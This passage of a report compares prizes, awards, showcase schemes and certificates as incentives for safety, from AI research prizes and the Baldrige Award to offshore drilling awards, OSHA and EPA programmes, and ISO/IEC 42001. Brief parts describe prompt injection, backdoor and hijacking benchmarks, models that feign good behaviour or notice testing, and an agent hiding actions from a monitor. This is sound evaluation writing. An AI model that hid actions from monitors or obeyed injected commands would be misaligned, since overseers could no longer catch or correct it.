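One remedy would be to set aside part of the purse for rerunning all the winning tasks on later models and publishing the results, whichever way they come out. This would probably be better than holding back part of a prize until the result has survived another generation of models. That rule would have withheld money from the Hindsight Neglect entry, even though researchers learned something from the reversal on that task. The organisers left $195,000 unspent, so they could have afforded the reruns.

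On Prompt Injection, by contrast, models first improved at copying or capitalising a text, then got worse as they became able to obey commands hidden in it. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to persist unless developers trained models to tell instructions apart from other text.

Researchers are still finding inverse scaling, though in narrower settings. The Prize's datasets helped motivate *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which presents tasks where models do worse when they reason for longer before answering. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 115 of 1,485 standard test problems, or about 8 per cent, in models of up to 405 billion parameters. Among that many problems, large models will do worse on some by chance, so it would be useful to test new models on the same 115. For models that handle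 images, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 subtasks on which larger models did worse in at least three of four model families. Only one, reasoning about a scene from several viewpoints, showed the effect in all four.

### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, ran the SafeBench competition to encourage new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for it. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

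| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking ability, on 40 professional-level exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether commands hidden in data can hijack an AI agent |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Ability to exploit 40 real flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that take images |
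| Poser | $20,000 | Ways of detecting a model that only pretends to behave well |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Ability to find errors in biology laboratory protocols |

CAIS said it gave the first prizes for relevance to current safety problems, applicability to the most advanced models and use of large datasets. Dataset size can't have counted for much in every case, since Cybench won a first prize with 40 tasks, while SAD, which has more than 13,000 questions, won a second prize.

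"Progress" also means different things for different winners. Models that improve on AgentDojo are harder to hijack, which is a direct gain in safety, whereas models that improve on Cybench are better at hacking. Gains on CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench can also make models more dangerous, and arguably so can gains on SAD, because a model that understands its situation may be able to tell when someone is testing it. These four benchmarks reduce harm only if a developer or government responds to a high score, for instance by restricting access to the model. The jury could judge the quality of the measurement, but not whether anyone would act on it.

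At least two of the winners were already successful. Before the announcement, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes had used Cybench to evaluate models. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition* notes that the company's researchers and ETH Zurich had released AgentDojo the year before and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading conference. The awards can't have caused this success, although the hope of winning may have encouraged some entrants. But the SafeBench jury could see that people found these two benchmarks useful, a kind of evidence the ELK judges didn't have.

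### Attention and quality

Prizes can draw people to a subject and improve their work, but the evidence for the first effect is much stronger. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) studied more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines and compared those that had won a prize with similar topics that had not. Over the five to ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics produced 40 per cent more papers, gained 33 per cent more citations and attracted 37 per cent more newcomers. Funding did not explain the difference. Growth was greater when the prize carried money, rewarded recent work or belonged to a single discipline.

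Matching topics in this way can't rule out that juries pick topics that are about to grow anyway. The figures are also weak evidence about quality. If papers rise by 40 per cent and citations by 33 per cent, the average paper receives about 5 per cent fewer citations than its counterpart in a topic without a prize. This rough calculation from two separate estimates gives no reason to think that the work got better, though it doesn't prove that it got worse.

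Attention can also fade if a prize doesn't become prestigious. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* describes an earlier contest for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The contest received 40, 37, 12 and then 10 entries over its four rounds. The explanations on record are a lack of prestige and the time organisers had to put in.

Grants can attract more interest than prizes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and its partners have assembled £27 million for alignment research. The first round drew more than 800 applications, about twice as many as the ELK, Inverse Scaling and SafeBench contests combined. But because grants pay researchers before the work is done, judges have to assess plans instead of results.

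Two experiments tested whether awards change behaviour. In one, reported in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Jana Gallus randomly chose which of about 4,000 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia received a purely symbolic award, so the recipients were on average no better than the others. The award raised the share who were still active in the following month by about 20 per cent, and some of the effect lasted for a year. Volunteers evidently value recognition even when it brings no money or career benefit. However, the experiment mainly measured whether editors stayed, which doesn't show that they wrote better articles.

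Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021) got a very different result in *The Demotivating Effect (and Unintended Message) of Awards*, an experiment with 15,329 American school pupils. They told one group in advance that perfect attendance over the coming month would earn an award. A second group received a surprise award for perfect attendance in the past, and a third group received nothing. The promised award had no effect on average, and attendance among those pupils fell once the offer had ended. Pupils who received the surprise award had about 8 per cent more absences in the following month than pupils who got nothing. Follow-up surveys suggest that the surprise award led pupils to think they had attended more than their classmates and more than the school expected.

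The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why one award worked and the other didn't. One plausible reason is that the Wikipedia award was a welcome into a voluntary community, while the school award treated an obligation as an achievement. This distinction would matter for a prize that rewarded AI developers for their own safety practices, which none of the three research prizes did. For example, a developer that won an award for reporting every serious incident might conclude that its competitors report fewer and that full reporting isn't really expected.

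## Awards for well-run and safe companies

A jury for a company award, unlike one for a research prize, has to judge the daily work of thousands of people, usually from a written application, a count of faults or a visit. Two American award systems combined these in different ways. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award goes to organisations that apply and then let outside examiners in. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling until 2010, chose the winners of its safety awards itself, using inspection records and its inspectors' opinions. Researchers have followed winners of quality awards for years afterwards. A harsher test of the offshore award came when a well belonging to BP, one of the finalists, blew out 13 days before the ceremony.

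### How the Baldrige Award works

Congress created the Baldrige Award in 1987, when many American manufacturers were losing customers to Japanese competitors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs it. Applicants describe their methods and results in writing, following published criteria worth 1,000 points. In the early years, customer satisfaction carried 300 points, more than any other category. The rest covered leadership, use of information, planning, staff, quality control and product quality.

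Volunteer examiners score each application separately, then discuss their scores to resolve differences. The strongest applicants get a site visit, and a panel of judges recommends the winners. Every applicant receives a feedback report on its strengths and weaknesses, so a firm can learn from applying even if it doesn't win. Winners are expected to share their methods with other organisations.

The visits were thorough from the start. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that in the award's first year, examiners at Westinghouse talked to hundreds of employees and some customers, and travelled to plants in two states. "You can't bluff your way through this exam," one applicant told the paper. But an early examiner, interviewed on NIST's official blog, said his team learned on the first visit how much effort the company had put into preparing for it. A firm would find it hard to coach hundreds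 of employees, but if it knows when examiners are coming, it can still make sure they see it at its best.

NIST's *Baldrige Award Recipients 1988–2012* counts 93 winners in 25 years, fewer than four a year. They were the best of the organisations that applied, and much of American industry did not apply.

### Did the winners do better?

Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), made an early study of the question in *Management Practices* (1991). *Measuring Quality Progress*, a NASA report, says that the GAO studied 20 Baldrige applicants that had scored highly in 1988 or 1989. The GAO concluded that the practices in the Baldrige criteria caused better business performance. A study of 20 high scorers can't establish that without comparing them with low scorers or firms that never applied.

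Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?*, added a comparison group. In total quality management (TQM), all staff continually look for ways to improve products and processes. Hendricks and Singhal treated a quality award, whether the Baldrige or another, as a sign that a firm had put TQM into effect. They compared winners with control firms over ten years, from six years before the first award to three years after it. The winners did better on measures based on operating income, which is sales minus the costs of production, selling and administration, before depreciation. Strategos, a consultancy, puts the average rise in winners' operating income at 91 per cent once TQM was in place. Inflation and general growth would have produced some of that rise anyway, so the gap between winners and controls is more informative.

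Share prices give the clearest estimate of the gap. In Hendricks and Singhal's later paper, *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs*, winners' shares did no better than those of matched firms during the five years when the winning firms were introducing TQM. Over the next five years, the winners' shares returned 38 to 46 per cent more on average, depending on the control group. The lack of any earlier difference suggests that the juries weren't just picking firms whose shares were already doing well.

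These studies are stronger evidence that an award predicts good performance than that TQM causes it. Firms chose to apply, and managers who expect good years are probably more likely to enter. Comparing winners with applicants that narrowly lost would remove much of this bias. Prediction may be enough for a buyer choosing a supplier, but a government deciding whether to push every firm towards the same practices needs to know whether those practices improve performance.

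Stock indices built from winners are much weaker evidence. For some years NIST published the results of a hypothetical portfolio of Baldrige winners, and supporters cited it when it beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies. But few winners have publicly traded shares, so one or two of them can decide the result, and the S&P 500 isn't a matched control group. Critics have picked examples too. A column in Design World points out that anyone who bought shares in Motorola or IBM, two early winners, on the day of the award would have earned only low single-digit returns a year over the following decades. Two companies are also too few to show how winners do in general.

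### Wallace Company after the ceremony

Wallace, the best-known failure among the winners, was a family-owned distributor of pipes and valves in Houston, so it had no share price for an index to include. It had 280 employees and sales of $79 million in 1989. The official profile, NIST's *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award 1990 Recipient Wallace Co., Inc* (2017), reports that between 1987 and 1990 its share of on-time deliveries rose from 75 to 92 per cent and its market share from 10.4 to 18 per cent. Operating profits through 1989 had increased 7.4 times. Wallace tracked 72 processes that affected deliveries and invoices, and had spent about $2 million on formal training.

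Wallace filed for bankruptcy protection in January 1992. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Going for Broke*, a consultant brought in to rescue the firm said it had been losing $300,000 a month while its managers led tours and gave lectures. That comes to $3.6 million a year, or about 4.6 per cent of its 1989 sales.

Both accounts could be true. The profit figures in the profile start in the mid-1980s, when the Gulf Coast economy was in a slump and a small profit could easily multiply, and they stop at 1989. Better deliveries also cost money, and customers may not have paid enough extra to cover it. The consultant had some reason to blame the previous management, so her account of the tours deserves caution. It is plausible, though, because sharing methods takes up a larger share of a small firm's time than a large one's. Wallace's five top leaders ran its quality programme, and at least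 one of them took part in every quality activity, so time spent on visitors could easily have left them less time for the firm's finances.

One bankruptcy among dozens of winners doesn't show that the award picks badly, but it exposed a gap in the early criteria, which had no category for profits. An examiner could correctly give Wallace high marks for satisfied customers without asking whether the firm made money. From 1997 the criteria gave 450 of the 1,000 points to business results, including financial ones. Congress also opened the award to schools and hospitals, and later to other nonprofits. It stopped funding the programme in 2012, which left the programme to rely on fees and donations.

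Other winners have been distracted by success too. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied more than 250 chief executives who had won awards from business magazines and similar bodies. A simple before-and-after comparison would have misled them, because executives usually win after an exceptional year. If the winners' firms have just performed 2 standard deviations above average, and the correlation between one year's performance and the next is 0.3, their expected performance the following year is only 0.6 standard deviations above average, even if the award has no effect.

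Malmendier and Tate therefore estimated each executive's chance of winning from facts about the person and the firm, then matched each winner with the non-winner whose chance was closest (*Superstar CEOs*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009). The winners' firms later did worse than the matched firms. The winners also received more pay and spent more time on outside activities such as sitting on other boards and writing books. The effects were strongest in firms with weak oversight of management.

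This is the opposite of what Hendricks and Singhal found for quality awards. One possible reason is that magazines praise a person for results everyone can already see, while quality awards recognise how an organisation works. A famous executive can also use an award to get higher pay more easily than a warehouse team can. The studies cover different awards and different firms, so comparing them can't establish why their findings differ.

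### What the offshore safety awards measured

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) gave its Safety Award for Excellence (SAFE) from 1983, and companies could not enter themselves. *MMS Safety Award for Excellence (SAFE) Selection Criteria* describes two steps for the national award. The agency first counted each company's rule violations over the year, weighted them by the harm they could cause, and divided the total by the number of components its inspectors had checked. It then discussed the best scorers with the field offices, whose inspectors knew the condition of the equipment and the attitude of the staff. A death in offshore operations or a significant spill during the year normally disqualified a company. District offices also gave their own awards, based on nominations by inspectors.

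This design was better than the Baldrige Award's in several ways. The evidence came from the regulator, the count allowed for the size of each company's operations, and a firm could not win by writing a good application.

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the well caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Accounts of the disaster sometimes credit the two companies with recent awards they had not won.

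| Award | BP | Transocean |
|---|---|---|
| National, 1992 | Won, jointly with Conoco | – |
| National, for 1998 | – | Won |
| District, 2006 | Won in Houma | Won in Lafayette |
| District, 2008 | Won in New Orleans and Houma | Won in Lafayette |
| National, presented in May 2009 | Finalist | Possibly a finalist |
| District, presented on 15 April 2010 | None | None |
| National, due on 3 May 2010 | Finalist | Not a finalist |

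The Minerals Management Service (MMS) page *Safety Award For Excellence* gives the older national results, and Rigzone's *MMS Names SAFE Program Winners in Gulf of Mexico Region* lists the district awards for 2008. In 2009 Devon Energy won the national award for large operators, and Noble Drilling won the one for drilling contractors. Danenberger (2009), written by the MMS official in charge of offshore regulation, lists Transocean among that year's finalists, but Offshore's *MMS announces Safety Awards for Excellence (SAFE) finalists* does not.

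The record for 2010 is thinner because the agency's successor, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, took down the awards page, according to its *Statement on SAFE Awards*. A copy on the political blog Daily Kos (2010) names BP, Eni and Exxon Mobil as the finalists among large operators. The district awards are better documented. The Minerals Management Service's *MMS Recognizes Companies for Safety Excellence* (2010), dated five days before the blowout, does not list BP or Transocean among the winners.

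Transocean still used its record in its defence. In *Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Strategy and Implications*, his testimony to Congress as the company's chief executive, Newman (2010) said that the MMS had given Transocean "one of its top prizes for safety" in 2009. He was probably referring to the Lafayette award, which covered work in a single district and was one of five that the Gulf districts gave to drilling contractors for 2008.

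BP's place among the 2010 finalists owed much to what the MMS counted. The agency classified operators by how much oil and gas they produced and how many components they had in service, such as pumps, pipelines and compressors. BP produced 188 million barrels in American waters in 2009, more than any company before or since, so its production platforms would have dominated its score. Suppose that inspectors check 5,000 production components at a company and find nothing wrong, then check 100 items on its drilling operations and find 5 violations. The overall rate is about 0.1 per cent, although the rate for drilling is 5 per cent. A competitor with 10 violations among 2,000 components, evenly spread, would look five times worse. (The numbers are invented, and weighting violations by severity would reduce the problem without removing it.)

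The award also excluded accidents on land. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, and a BP pipeline in Alaska had spilled about 5,000 barrels in 2006. Neither could count against BP, even though its managers were responsible for operations both on land and offshore.

### Personal injury rates and process safety

The Texas City explosion had already shown that a common safety measure could mislead. Afterward, BP set up an independent panel under former secretary of state James Baker to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished two kinds of hazard. Personal safety hazards cause accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards cause releases of dangerous materials or energy, such as explosions, which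 are rare but can kill many people at once.

BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The panel found that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Handrails and driving rules prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. The Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007) notes that BP tracked some figures relevant to process safety but did not understand or accept what they meant.

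The usual measure, the total recordable incident rate, makes the mistake easy because it counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. The rate is the number of injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Transocean had about 18,000 employees in 2010. If each worked 2,000 hours, the nine Transocean workers who died on the Deepwater Horizon would have added only 0.05 to its rate.

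Transocean therefore reported 2010 as its "best year in safety performance", according to ENR's *Executives of Firm in Gulf Oil Spill Get 'Safety' Bonuses* (2011). Its executives received two thirds of their target safety bonus, and the company later apologised for the wording, gCaptain reported. Newman told Congress that the 2009 rate was the company's best ever, but he later testified that four workers had died in separate incidents within 92 days that year, according to the Jackson Free Press. Transocean temporarily stopped work across its fleet and paid its executives no bonuses for 2009. Its managers sensibly gave more weight to the four deaths than to the record-low rate.

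An award based on the injury rate would have ranked Transocean higher in both years. The MMS avoided this mistake because it inspected equipment and disqualified companies after a death. But it came close to a related mistake by treating a clean record on production platforms as evidence about the whole company, including its drilling. A scheme for AI developers could do the same if it counted frequent, minor faults, such as a chatbot's rude or false answers, and took a low count to mean that the developer had its most capable agents under control.

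### What the inspectors noticed

The strongest evidence for visits comes from the 2009 national award, which went to Devon instead of BP. Bud Danenberger ran the MMS's offshore regulatory programmes until he retired in January 2010. On his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy (2022), he recalls that inspections of thousands of components on BP's production platforms in 2008 found no violations. BP's drilling record was not as good, and inspectors also reported concerns about safety and compliance in its drilling, which is why BP did not win.

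Danenberger wrote this twelve years after the event, and he defends the awards, so he has an interest in showing that the inspectors' judgement worked. The official results confirm that Devon won. If his account is right, inspectors noticed a weakness in BP's drilling about a year before the blowout, when the count of violations made the company look almost perfect. The Baldrige examiners' interviews can also reveal problems missing from the written record, since employees can describe what their employer leaves out of an application.

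As far as Danenberger's account shows, the MMS used the inspectors' comments only to choose between finalists. BP lost an award, but he doesn't mention any closer supervision of its drilling. The inspectors' concerns may also have had little influence the following year. Danenberger understands that BP was the leading candidate for the award in May 2010, although he had left by then and took no part in the decision. BP may have improved, or the inspectors may have had less to say. The two districts that had honoured BP for 2008 chose Anadarko and Eni for 2009, but this is weak evidence of a decline because each district could pick only one large operator.

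Neither inspections nor counts gave warning of what went wrong at Macondo. Investigators later blamed a failed cement job and a misread pressure test, among other things. The crew and engineers made the critical decisions on one well within a few days. An inspector making occasional visits would have had to arrive at the right moment and recognise the mistake.

Past accidents could not have revealed the danger either, because they were too rare. According to Danenberger, companies had drilled 25,000 wells in federal waters over the previous 25 years without a death from loss of well control. If the average risk of such an accident is 1 in 25,000 per well, an average operator that drills 50 wells a year has a 99.8 per cent chance of a year without one. An operator ten times as dangerous still has a 98 per cent chance, so a jury that compares their records after one year will almost certainly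 see no difference.

The MMS announced its finalists in advance but kept the winners secret until the lunch, partly in case a winner had a serious accident before the presentation. Danenberger writes that this had never happened in 30 years. Eight days after the blowout, the agency postponed the lunch (Minerals Management Service, *2010 Offshore Industry Safety Awards Postponed*, 2010), and it never held the event. If the well had blown out three weeks later, BP might already have received the award.

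## Showcase programmes for model workplaces and AI practices

A showcase programme presents its members as models for as long as they belong, whereas the offshore safety award honoured a company for one year's record. The programme's organiser therefore has to keep checking members and remove any that get worse. Two American agencies ran large showcase programmes, and auditors later examined how well they checked and removed members. The organisers of newer collections of AI practices mostly avoid this problem by declining to vouch for what they publish.

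### How a workplace joins the Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, started the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982. According to the Government Accountability Office's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a worksite at the time needed a safety management system that had run for at least a year to qualify, with committed managers, involved employees, thorough hazard analysis, hazard controls and training. It could have no enforcement action under way and no wilful violation in the previous three years. Its injury and illness rates also had to be below its industry's average.

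Three to five OSHA staff then visited for about four days, interviewed employees and managers, and walked through the site. Trained volunteers from other member sites did part of this work. Sites that passed with top marks joined the Star programme, which had no time limit, and OSHA revisited them every three to five years. Sites that needed some improvement could join a lower level called Merit.

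In return, OSHA stopped routine inspections of members, though it still inspected after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. This frees inspectors for more dangerous workplaces but removes a source of independent evidence about whether a member is still safe. Between visits, OSHA relied heavily on injury rates that the sites reported themselves.

OSHA also wanted the programme to grow. It gave its regional offices targets for new members, and the total, including sites in state-run programmes, rose from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. In 2008 it relaxed the injury condition so that a site could beat its industry's average for any one of the latest three years, instead of having to beat the latest average.

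### Sites that stayed in after deaths

GAO looked at 30 member sites where 32 workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five sites had withdrawn, and OSHA had put another five on conditional status for a year. It let 17 stay until their next scheduled review and had not yet reviewed three because its inspectors were still investigating. One of the 17 had three separate fatalities. Another site received ten citations related to a death, seven of them for serious violations, and kept its Star status. The programme's files recorded none of the regional offices' decisions about these sites, so GAO had to reconstruct them from inspection files and interviews.

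The deaths alone don't show that OSHA had admitted dangerous workplaces. GAO's figures for the number and average size of sites imply that federal members employed roughly half a million people over this period. That makes about one death per 100,000 workers a year, compared with perhaps four or five nationally. This estimate ignores differences between industries, and OSHA may have missed some deaths, since GAO found one site that the regions had left off their list. The more damaging finding is that after a death, even one linked to serious violations, OSHA often did not promptly decide whether the site was still a model.

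High injury rates did not reliably lead to removal either. In 2007, 12 per cent of sites had at least one three-year average injury rate above their industry's average. One site reported 10.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, against an industry average of 2.4. Another had been above its industry's average in each of the previous four years and was still in the Star programme.

Some of the low rates were also wrong. Where GAO could compare a site's annual report with what OSHA found on its visit, the two differed in 35 per cent of cases. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. In almost 80 per cent of cases, the regional office had not obtained the approval it needed to look at medical records and verify the rates. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury condition to pressure workers not to report injuries. If so, the condition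 could have made a site look safer but left it more dangerous, because managers would not have learned about hazards they needed to fix.

### OSHA's reply and the later audits

OSHA agreed to document its decisions better and tighten its controls, but it promised only to keep refining its measures of whether the programme worked. Its officials had told GAO that members' low injury rates were the best evidence that it did. OSHA had also commissioned a study from Gallup, but only 34 per cent of sites completed the questionnaire, nobody validated their answers, and GAO judged the findings unreliable.

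The reforms began within months. In *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*, Barab (2009), then OSHA's acting head, gave the agency's regional offices 30 days to carry out a first set of changes. Regions had to report any death to headquarters immediately and put the follow-up in the member's file, and headquarters audited a selection of files each year. Inspection teams had to compare the injury rates they found with those the site had reported. OSHA also clarified how to review schemes that reward workers for safety.

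GAO eventually marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. That seems generous for the third, which asked for specific performance goals and measures. OSHA's main response was a working group that produced 34 recommendations of its own, nine of which OSHA had fully carried out by March 2013.

Later that year, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found many of the same problems. Of 1,834 participants, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average and another 79 had been cited for serious, wilful or repeat violations. Most of these stayed in the programme. OSHA's rules allowed three or four years to establish that a rate was too high, then two more for the site to bring it down, so a site could remain in the programme with an above-average rate for up to six years.

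OSHA answered that injury rates were only one of many factors, and that a site above the average was not necessarily failing its workers. This is partly right, because small sites have so few injuries that luck can push their rates above the average. A site with 50 workers and a true injury rate of half an industry average of 2.4 would average 1.8 injuries in three years, but it would have about an 11 per cent chance of having enough to exceed the industry average. For a site with 145 workers, the median size in 2008, the chance is only about 2 per cent. Luck is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a small site before expelling it, but not to wait years before looking. It also can't plausibly explain a rate four times the average at a large site.

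OSHA's follow-up of deaths did improve. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2017) found that 23 of 1,410 participants had reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016, and that OSHA had properly considered whether each should stay in the programme. However, OSHA could still miss deaths among contractors' workers.

### What the low injury rates show

OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* covers 1,006 fixed sites outside construction in the federal programme. Their injury rates averaged 53 per cent below those of their industries, and 479 of them recorded no injuries. OSHA estimates that the sites avoided 3,605 injuries.

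But a low injury rate is a condition of joining, so members would look better than average even if membership changed nothing. To estimate the programme's effect, OSHA would need matched control sites, as in the studies of quality-award winners. The low rates could still help someone choose a safe workplace, provided the sites reported them accurately, but they are no reason to think that copying a member's safety system would halve another firm's injuries.

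The current rules, in OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), took effect in June 2026. They expand the required safety system to seven elements, including a separate one for contractor coordination. They also keep the two-year plan for members whose three-year rates rise above the national average. A new Elite distinction goes to members with at least 15 consecutive years of Star recognition, and an Emeritus one to former members with at least 25. Both have other criteria, but long service is informative only if OSHA would have noticed a decline during those years.

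### Performance Track and its stretch goals

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Performance Track in 2000 for factories and other facilities that did more than environmental law required. The agency said it expected that identifying and rewarding the best performers would lead other firms to copy them.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) lists four criteria for joining Performance Track: an environmental management system, outreach to the public, a record of complying with the law, and a commitment to continuous improvement. For the last, a facility chose two to four goals, such as using less water or producing less hazardous waste, and had three years to meet them. Members became a low priority for routine federal inspections and could qualify for lighter reporting duties. The EPA accepted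 about three quarters of applications, and the programme had 417 active members by January 2007.

The inspector general drew a random sample of 40 members. Not every test applied to every facility, because some had not finished a three-year cycle, had not been inspected or did not report toxic releases.

| Test | Facilities tested | Facilities that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Met all their environmental commitments | 30 | 2 |
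| Matched or beat their sector on every measure of compliance | 35 | 22 |
| Released less toxic material than their sector's average in 2003 | 27 | 22 |

The first result attracted the most attention, and the EPA objected to it. The agency had encouraged members to set "stretch" goals that they might miss, and it noted that the 30 facilities had met or exceeded half of their 118 goals. That figure is roughly consistent with the first result. If a facility has four goals and an even chance of meeting each, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all four is 1 in 16, which would give about two facilities out of 30. The auditors' headline result therefore makes the members look worse than they were. Across the whole sample, facilities improved on their starting points by an average of 16 per cent, although five of the 40 got worse.

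Stretch goals still make a showcase hard to interpret, because a neighbour or an investor who reads a published commitment can't tell whether the facility will probably achieve it or only hopes to. Missing a goal was not grounds for removal, so a facility could gain credit for an ambitious promise at little risk. The EPA also didn't validate members' progress reports. Each facility chose which two to four areas to report on, so it could publicise a cut in its water use while its air pollution rose.

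The comparison with other facilities is more favourable, but less so than it looks, because toxic releases are often concentrated in a few very large emitters. These pull up the average, so most facilities in a sector may be below it. In an EPA-funded study, Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash at Harvard did not find that members performed better than comparable facilities that had never applied. They found that members were mainly "joiners", facilities that valued outside recognition and already cultivated an image of environmental responsibility.

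The EPA was also reluctant to expel members for breaking the law. By August 2006 it had not asked any facility to leave over compliance violations, although its rules required a sustained record of compliance and its database showed 20 facilities with current significant violations. Five facilities in the auditors' sample, including two chemical plants, had no inspections on which to judge their compliance. The agency did ask 20 members to leave for not submitting reports and 25 for inadequate management systems.

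### Why Performance Track ended

Lisa Jackson, the Obama administration's new head of the EPA, ended the programme in 2009. Environmental groups had been attacking it for years. According to *An Assessment of EPA's National Environmental Performance Track Program*, critics included the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Integrity Project, whose objections had 30 cosigners. The Philadelphia Inquirer had also published a hostile investigation in December 2008.

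The inspector general had recommended repairing the programme, not closing it, and the EPA had agreed to every recommendation. The change of government and the bad publicity probably contributed more to the closure than any evidence about pollution. There was little such evidence to defend the programme with. The EPA avoided attributing members' improvements solely to their membership, and it never reported whether other firms had copied the members, although the programme's design depended on this.

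### Collections of AI practices

Organisers of AI showcases generally make weaker claims about their contributors than the two American agencies did. In June 2023 the UK government, working with the trade association techUK, launched a portfolio of AI assurance techniques, which are tests, audits and other ways of finding out whether a system is trustworthy. Organisations submit case studies of techniques they use or sell, and the standard format includes a heading for limitations. The government says that including a case study does not mean it endorses the technique or the organisation.

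The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) maintains a broader catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, open to submissions from the tools' creators and third parties. In a disclaimer, the OECD attributes the content to the original authors and states that it has not vetted or endorsed the material.

In February 2025 the OECD also launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. Developers voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Common questions make it easier to compare companies and to notice what one has left out. But the answers are the companies' own accounts, so they have the same weakness as the documents used to rank AI developers.

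The World Economic Forum's MINDS programme is closer to a prize, because the forum selects a group of AI projects from the applicants. It looks for real-world impact, so selection is better evidence that an AI system was useful than that its developer controlled the risks. None of these arrangements gives contributors much reason to describe a practice that failed.

### Reading an entry before copying it

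An invented entry shows what a reader would need to ask. A developer says it has installed an automatic monitor that reads everything its AI agents do and flags unauthorised actions. It claims that the monitor "catches 95 per cent of unauthorised actions", citing a test in which the monitor flagged 190 of the 200 such actions that staff had planted in the logs. Under limitations, the developer mentions "some false alarms".

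Suppose the claim is true and a second developer copies the monitor. Its agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are unauthorised. The monitor flags 95 of these, along with 1 per cent of the harmless actions, which is about 10,000 false alarms. If the second developer can check 500 alarms a day and picks them at random, it will find about five of the 100 unauthorised actions. The first developer may have had far more reviewers, or a good way of sorting the alarms, and not mentioned it because it seemed routine.

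The second developer would therefore need to know the false alarm rate, the number of reviewers and what they do when they confirm an alarm. It would also need to know who designed the 200 planted actions. If the monitor's builders designed them, the test may contain mainly misbehaviour they had already thought of, and an agent that tries to hide its actions could be much harder to catch. Finally, the developer would need to know whether anyone else has tried the monitor and stopped using it.

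An entry with all these details would be longer and less flattering, but it would let another company decide whether the monitor was worth copying. The existing entry shows only that such monitors exist.

### Can a catalogue spread ideas without endorsing them?

The defence of an unvetted catalogue is that it sets out only to list practices. Nobody yet knows which AI safety practices work best, and an organiser that demanded proof would have almost nothing to publish. A small company that has never tested a model for bias can learn from a catalogue what kinds of test are available and then investigate them itself. For such a company, the defence is sound, and a disclaimer is more honest than a "gold standard" label like the one the EPA gave Performance Track.

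It works less well for readers who treat inclusion as a recommendation. Publication by a government or the OECD gives an entry some of the publisher's credibility, and a contributor can tell customers that its product appears in an official collection without repeating the disclaimer. Performance Track's members said in surveys that EPA recognition and collaboration with the agency were the most valuable parts of membership. The EPA did assess members, so its recognition meant more than a listing does, but the commercial appeal is similar.

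Disclaimers also can't correct for unpublished failures. If 20 companies try a useless technique and incidents happen to decrease at ten of them, only those ten will have a success story to submit. A reader who finds ten favourable case studies and no unfavourable ones will reasonably think the technique works, even if every case study is accurate and carries a disclaimer.

The claim that catalogues spread ideas also needs evidence. Page views would show only that people had read an entry. An organiser could ask a sample of readers a year later what they had adopted, changed or abandoned, then publish the answers beside the original entry. This would cost far less than inspecting every contributor, and the catalogue would begin to record failures without the organiser having to endorse anything.

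## Management-system certificates and ISO/IEC 42001

A certifier does some checking, whereas the OECD can publish a developer's account of its safety work without any. But a certifier checks less than many customers would assume from the word "certified". The main standard for certifying organisations that make or use AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published in December 2023. A certificate means that an outside auditor found the organisation managing its AI work as the standard requires, within a scope the organisation chose, but it does not rate any model as safe.

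### What the standard requires

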